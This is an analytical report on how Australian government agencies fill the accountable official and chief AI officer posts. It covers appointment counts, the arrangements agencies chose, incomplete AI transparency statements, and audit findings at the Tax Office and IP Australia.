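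A bigger problem is that Finance's pack does not explain who decides when the two officials cannot agree. The head of the agency could presumably step in, and a committee like Finance's lets the officials debate the matter. Without such an arrangement, the more senior official may prevail. iTnews found that the foreign affairs department's CAIO reported to its chief information officer, who was also its AO. A CAIO who reports to the AO may challenge the AO too little, whereas iTnews predicted conflict between the two.

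### Blurred accountability and the order of deadlines

The Social Cyber Institute's editorial *AI “Accountable Officials” In the APS* makes two further objections. It is dated 4 May 2025, but that must be wrong because the editorial discusses the APS AI Plan of November 2025 and version 2.0 of the AI policy, which followed in December. It also treats July 2026 as in the future. The institute probably meant 4 May 2026, but nothing in the editorial confirms this.

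The institute first objects that agencies can combine or divide the roles in too many ways. An executive with several jobs may not give AI enough attention, while spreading the work across several people may make it unclear who answers for the results. The editorial gives no example of either problem. Formally, the AO still answers for the policy and, from 15 December 2026, a use case owner will answer for each in-scope use. The objection is stronger for the CAIO, who is "accountable for driving adoption" but has no targets to meet. If an agency makes poor use of AI for two years, the documents do not make clear whether the CAIO, the agency head or anyone else should explain why.

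The institute also objects that agencies had to form their AI strategies before they had to appoint someone to lead the work. It confuses the documents, calling the AI policy the "Policy to appoint CAIOs", but it is right about the order. The Digital Transformation Agency's deadline for strategic positions, 15 June 2026, fell 15 days before the deadline for appointing a CAIO.

According to Information Age, 56 bodies, including corporate entities, had appointed a CAIO by 15 June. Finance knew of five corporate appointments in late May and 18 by 1 July. If no agency withdrew an appointment, between 38 and 51 of the 104 non-corporate entities had a CAIO when their strategies were due, so more than half did not. This estimate relies on Finance's figures, which may lag behind the actual appointments.

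But agencies could appoint a CAIO at any time after the plan's release, and IP Australia's had been in the post for about four months when the agency was due to release its strategy on 15 June. Because CAIOs come from the existing leadership, some may also have helped write their agency's strategy before they got the title. A CAIO who had no part in the strategy could still seek changes, but would have to persuade the colleagues who had just approved it.

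## Who holds the posts and what the record shows

Most agencies reported their CAIO to the Department of Finance in the last few weeks before the deadline. The counts do not all cover the same bodies:

| Date in 2026 | CAIOs reported | Bodies counted |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 42 | 37 of the 104 non-corporate entities, which had to appoint one, and 5 of the 74 corporate entities, which did not |
| 15 June | 56 | Both groups together |
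| 29 June | 113 | Both groups together |
| 1 July | 122 | 104 of the 106 non-corporate entities and 18 of the 74 corporate entities |
| 20 November | 123 | Every agency on Finance's public list, which does not separate the groups |

The May figures come from the Department of Finance's budget brief. Information Age reported Finance's figures for June and July. The total of 122 is the sum of the two July groups. The November figure is the number of names on GovAI's page.

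Between 22 May and 1 July, the number of non-corporate entities with a CAIO rose from 37 to 104. More than 60 per cent of the agencies required to appoint one therefore reported doing so in the last six weeks. Some may have chosen their CAIO earlier and told Finance late. Agencies could also move quickly because most only had to add a title to an existing executive's job.

The two agencies that missed the deadline were the Inspector-General of Taxation, which expected to report an appointment later in July, and the National Environmental Protection Agency, which had existed for one day. The Australian Energy Regulator, created the same week, appointed a CAIO in time. No Commonwealth company had told Finance of an appointment.

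By November, the public list included the Inspector-General of Taxation but not the National Environmental Protection Agency. The list is one name longer than the July total, so the only remaining gap among agencies with a duty seems to be the new environmental agency. The list gives only agencies' names, not the CAIOs' names, ranks or starting dates. Finance relies on agencies to report when a CAIO leaves, so an agency with a vacancy could stay on the list.

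### The early picture in December 2025

About six months before the deadline, iTnews asked 30 key departments and agencies how they would fill the post. Only 14 disclosed their plans:

- seven had given the role to an existing senior executive or planned to
- three wanted a standalone CAIO
- four had not decided

Another 13 did not reply in time. The Tax Office and Home Affairs pointed to a general statement from Finance, and the DTA only sent a link to its AI policy.

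Fewer than half of the agencies disclosed a plan, so the survey is a poor guide to how common each arrangement became. It showed that some agencies were considering a dedicated CAIO, although Finance expected them to choose from their existing leaders.

### How agencies fill the posts

No public list shows who holds the two posts, so the best evidence is what agencies publish about themselves. The *APS AI Tracker*, run by Ben Swift of the Australian National University, saves a copy of every transparency statement each day and records what has changed (Swift, 2025). An AI model writes the tracker's summaries of those changes. These summaries are weaker evidence than an agency's own words, so the table marks them as "tracker summary".

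| Arrangement | Agency | Who holds the posts | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in both | IP Australia | Deputy director general | Audit report, June 2026 |
| One person in both | Home Affairs | Chief data officer | Agency statement, March 2026 |
| One person in both, then two people | Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | A data and AI executive held both. The AO is now the executive director for digital, data and technology, and the CAIO is the executive director for markets | Agency statement, February 2026; tracker summary, September 2026 |
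| CAIO reports to the AO | Foreign Affairs and Trade | AO: chief information officer. CAIO: an SES level 1 officer in the same division | Department spokesperson, December 2025 |
| Technology chief as CAIO | Australian Electoral Commission | CAIO: chief information officer. AO: deputy electoral commissioner | Tracker summary, October 2026 |
| CAIO with AI in their job title | Administrative Review Tribunal | CAIO: chief data and AI officer | Tracker summary, April 2026 |
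| Agency head as CAIO | Geoscience Australia | CAIO: chief executive. AO: chief information and transformation officer | Tracker summary, October 2026 |
| Two AOs | DTA | AI branch manager and chief operating officer | Agency statement, May 2026 |
| One AO and one CAIO of equal rank | Finance | AO: head of the technology division. CAIO: head of AIDE | Agency statement, May 2026 |

Home Affairs has given both posts to its chief data officer, although it is a major department and Finance's guidance gives small organisations as its example of agencies that might combine them. Under the department's statement, reproduced in the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*, the chief data officer is responsible for "overseeing governance and assurance mechanisms" for AI. As CAIO, the same person oversees experimentation and argues for change. The Australian Federal Police also planned to combine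 the posts when iTnews asked in December.

In February, the *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* from ASIC, the corporate regulator, named the agency's senior executive leader for data, analytics and AI as both AO and CAIO. According to the APS AI Tracker, ASIC split the posts between two other executives on 4 September. The new CAIO runs the markets side, which is part of the regulator's main business, while the AO comes from technology. The tracker's entry gives no reason for the change.

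Giving the two posts to different officials does not guarantee that they can argue as equals. At Foreign Affairs and Trade, the CAIO worked for the AO, at least in December 2025. At Geoscience Australia, the chief executive is the CAIO, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Geoscience Australia*, so an AO who wants to slow a project down may have to resist the head of the agency. A chief executive can move projects forward, but this arrangement seems at least as likely to silence disagreement as combining the two posts.

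Finance's own arrangement avoids both problems. Two AOs chaired its AI committee in December, but by May one AO and one CAIO shared the chair. Both are first assistant secretaries, according to the statement reproduced in the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Finance*, so neither outranks the other. Finance's CAIO also heads AIDE. The Department of Finance's *AI in Government* (2026), a brief for the February hearings, records that AIDE's acting head was already the interim CAIO.

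The Electoral Commission has changed its AO but kept the same CAIO. The APS AI Tracker's *Australian Electoral Commission* lists the chief information officer as CAIO since February. A statement dated 31 July named the head of corporate services as AO, and one dated 25 October named the deputy electoral commissioner. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, moved the AO role from its chief information officer to its chief operating officer in December 2025 and back in February, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal*. Each new AO has to learn what AI the agency uses and which of the policy's requirements it has yet to meet.

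The tribunal's CAIO also works with the chief information officer in the process for approving AI uses. Finance's description of the role does not require the CAIO to take part in approvals.

Several agencies divide the AO's duties between two officials. The DTA's AOs are Ramsey Beydoun and Tom Gilmartin, according to its statement in the APS AI Tracker's *Digital Transformation Agency*. In December 2025, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) and the Commonwealth Ombudsman each divided the post between a chief operating officer and a chief information officer. The aged care regulator named two AOs in March 2026 and appointed a third official, its chief data and analytics officer, as CAIO in September, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission*.

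The Digital Transformation Agency is on the Department of Finance's list of agencies with a chief AI officer, but the statement naming its accountable officials does not identify the chief AI officer. The AI policy does not require the agency to name that officer, so the omission is not evidence that the post is vacant.

### Late and incomplete transparency statements

The longest public record for accountable officials is of whether their agencies published AI transparency statements. Nearly 100 agencies had to publish by 28 February 2025, and almost 40 per cent missed the deadline, InnovationAus reported in *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline*. Only 55 had published by the following Monday. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reported that developers, auditors and advocates for privacy and disabled people thought the 55 statements were too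 general to show how AI affected the public.

Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, independently tested compliance. When they started in August 2025, they found no public list of the agencies bound by the policy and no central collection of statements. They searched government websites, first as a technically skilled member of the public might and then agency by agency. They read 110 statements, some of them voluntary.

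In November 2025, the DTA gave the researchers a list of 92 agencies that it considered bound by the policy. The researchers understood that the DTA regarded all 92 as compliant. One was the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which the government directory recorded as having ceased operating in 2014. The researchers could not find a statement or a website for it. Its inclusion suggests that nobody had checked the list carefully, though it does not discredit the other 91 entries.

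The researchers also listed 30 bodies that might be bound by the policy but for which they could find no statement. Probably fewer than 30 are breaking the rules. The list includes the National Disability Insurance Agency, for example, a corporate entity with no duty to publish. Johnson (2026), in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, reported that the DTA considered some of the 30 out of scope.

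Of the 110 statements, 11 did not record the appointment of an accountable official (AO), and eight of those came from bodies that were using AI. Another seven confirmed that an AO existed without giving the person's role or contact details. Agencies notify the Digital Transformation Agency of their AOs separately, so these posts may all have been filled. But a person worried about how one of these bodies uses AI could not tell from its statement whom to ask. The Australian Research Council published its AO's name, phone number and email address.

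The researchers recommended that the DTA put all the statements in one place, and it did so in March 2026. DTA (2026) reported that by then all 94 agencies subject to the requirement had published statements, as had 20 volunteers. The number of volunteers had risen to 21 by July. The APS AI Tracker covers a different, longer list of agencies. In mid-June, its *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* counted 126 agencies, of which 112 had statements, 11 were exempt and three had not published. Those three may not be among the DTA's 94, so the two counts do not necessarily conflict.

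Full compliance here means that every agency has published a statement. The DTA links to the statements on its page *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026), but it makes agencies responsible for their accuracy and says it "does not validate or endorse" them. An AO can therefore meet this requirement with a vague statement. Weatherall and colleagues found that 19 of the 110 repeated or paraphrased the DTA's wording on public contact with AI, so readers could not tell whether the public dealt with AI directly.

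### The Tax Office audit

Auditors have had more access than outside researchers, but they have examined the posts only as part of broader audits. In February 2025, the Auditor-General reported on how the Australian Taxation Office governed AI across the organisation. The Australian National Audit Office later described the tax office's arrangements for governing, designing, deploying and monitoring AI as "partly effective".

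The auditors found that 74 per cent of the Tax Office's AI models in production did not have completed data ethics assessments, a serious gap for an agency that holds financial information on most adults in the country. But the Tax Office appointed its AO after much of the audit period had passed, and the CAIO post did not yet exist. The audit therefore shows how much work the AO had to do, but it can't be used to judge the AO's performance. A second audit of the same models would be a much better test of that.

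The ANAO's annual financial statement audits provide a rougher baseline for the whole government. In 2023–24, the last financial year before the AI policy, 64 per cent of the entities that used AI had internal policies on it, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. Only 27 per cent had policies on how to check that their AI was working properly. Agencies were already adopting more AI policies before they had to appoint AOs, so a later increase would not by itself prove that AOs caused it.

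### The IP Australia audit

The ANAO's audit of IP Australia, published in June 2026, focused on four AI tools that help patent examiners. The auditors also examined the agency's wider governance of AI, how it had built and deployed the tools, and whether it tracked their effects. They found its use of AI in the patent process largely effective, but its monitoring and reporting only partly effective.

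IP Australia had 30 AI tools in use across the agency in May 2026:

- 13 had completed and endorsed risk assessments
- five had draft assessments
- 12 had no documented assessment

IP Australia rated one of the 18 tools with a completed or draft assessment as medium risk and the other 17 as low. None of its AI decides whether an applicant gets a patent or another right. The missing assessments are therefore less alarming than they would be at an agency that uses AI to cut off payments, but nobody can be sure that the 12 unassessed tools are low-risk until someone assesses them. The agency had been assessing its older tools but, by April, had paused that work until it finished an internal review of its AI governance.

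IP Australia's AI inventory also left out six commercial generative AI tools for which the agency had licences. Its AI policy identified the accountable official but did not define what use case owners are responsible for or who fills that role. This was not yet a breach, because the requirement to name these owners had not started.

The ANAO found that IP Australia's AI governance improved after the agency appointed its AO in November 2024, but that large gaps remained 18 months later. The agency began requiring AI risk assessments in December 2024, set up its inventory in February 2025 and published its AI governance policy that May. It is unclear how much the AO contributed to these improvements, because an interim AI governance committee had started work in October 2024 and the agency was also taking part in a DTA trial of AI assurance. The ANAO did not try to separate these influences.

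There is even less evidence on the CAIO, who had been in the role for only about four months when the ANAO reported. The findings on benefits are the most relevant to the role, because finding worthwhile uses of AI is central to the CAIO's job. In 2019, IP Australia's executive board asked for a plan to track the time savings and quality improvements from AI, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone had started it. Staff described better quality and efficiency, but the agency had few measurements to support this. It has now agreed to monitor benefits, costs and risks more systematically.

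The audit also cannot show whether one person should hold both posts, because IP Australia has always had one person in both and the auditors did not compare it with an agency that splits them between two people.

### Parliament's audit committee and the missing follow-up

Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit also reported on the public sector's use of AI in February 2025. Its chair saw a need for effective and coordinated governance of AI across the public service. The committee made four recommendations, covering:

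- data on how public servants use and understand AI
- a working group for the whole of government
- a new joint parliamentary committee on AI and emerging technologies
- guidance from the DTA

The government had not responded by June 2026, 16 months later, according to the ANAO. In April 2026, the government had responded to a separate Senate committee's report on AI. The recommendation on data is still relevant to the CAIOs, because AIDE was still designing and testing its measures of AI use in May 2026. Without such data, neither Parliament nor the CAIOs can tell whether the appointments have increased useful adoption of AI.

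It is also unclear how much the CAIOs have worked together. The DTA gives AOs regular briefings, but Information Age understood in early July that the DTA's meetings with CAIOs had not begun. Finance intended to consult CAIOs on its communications plan after the 30 June deadline, and to start testing a shared library of AI uses in July with agencies nominated through their CAIOs. The public record does not show whether the DTA has since started its meetings or whether Finance has brought the whole group together.
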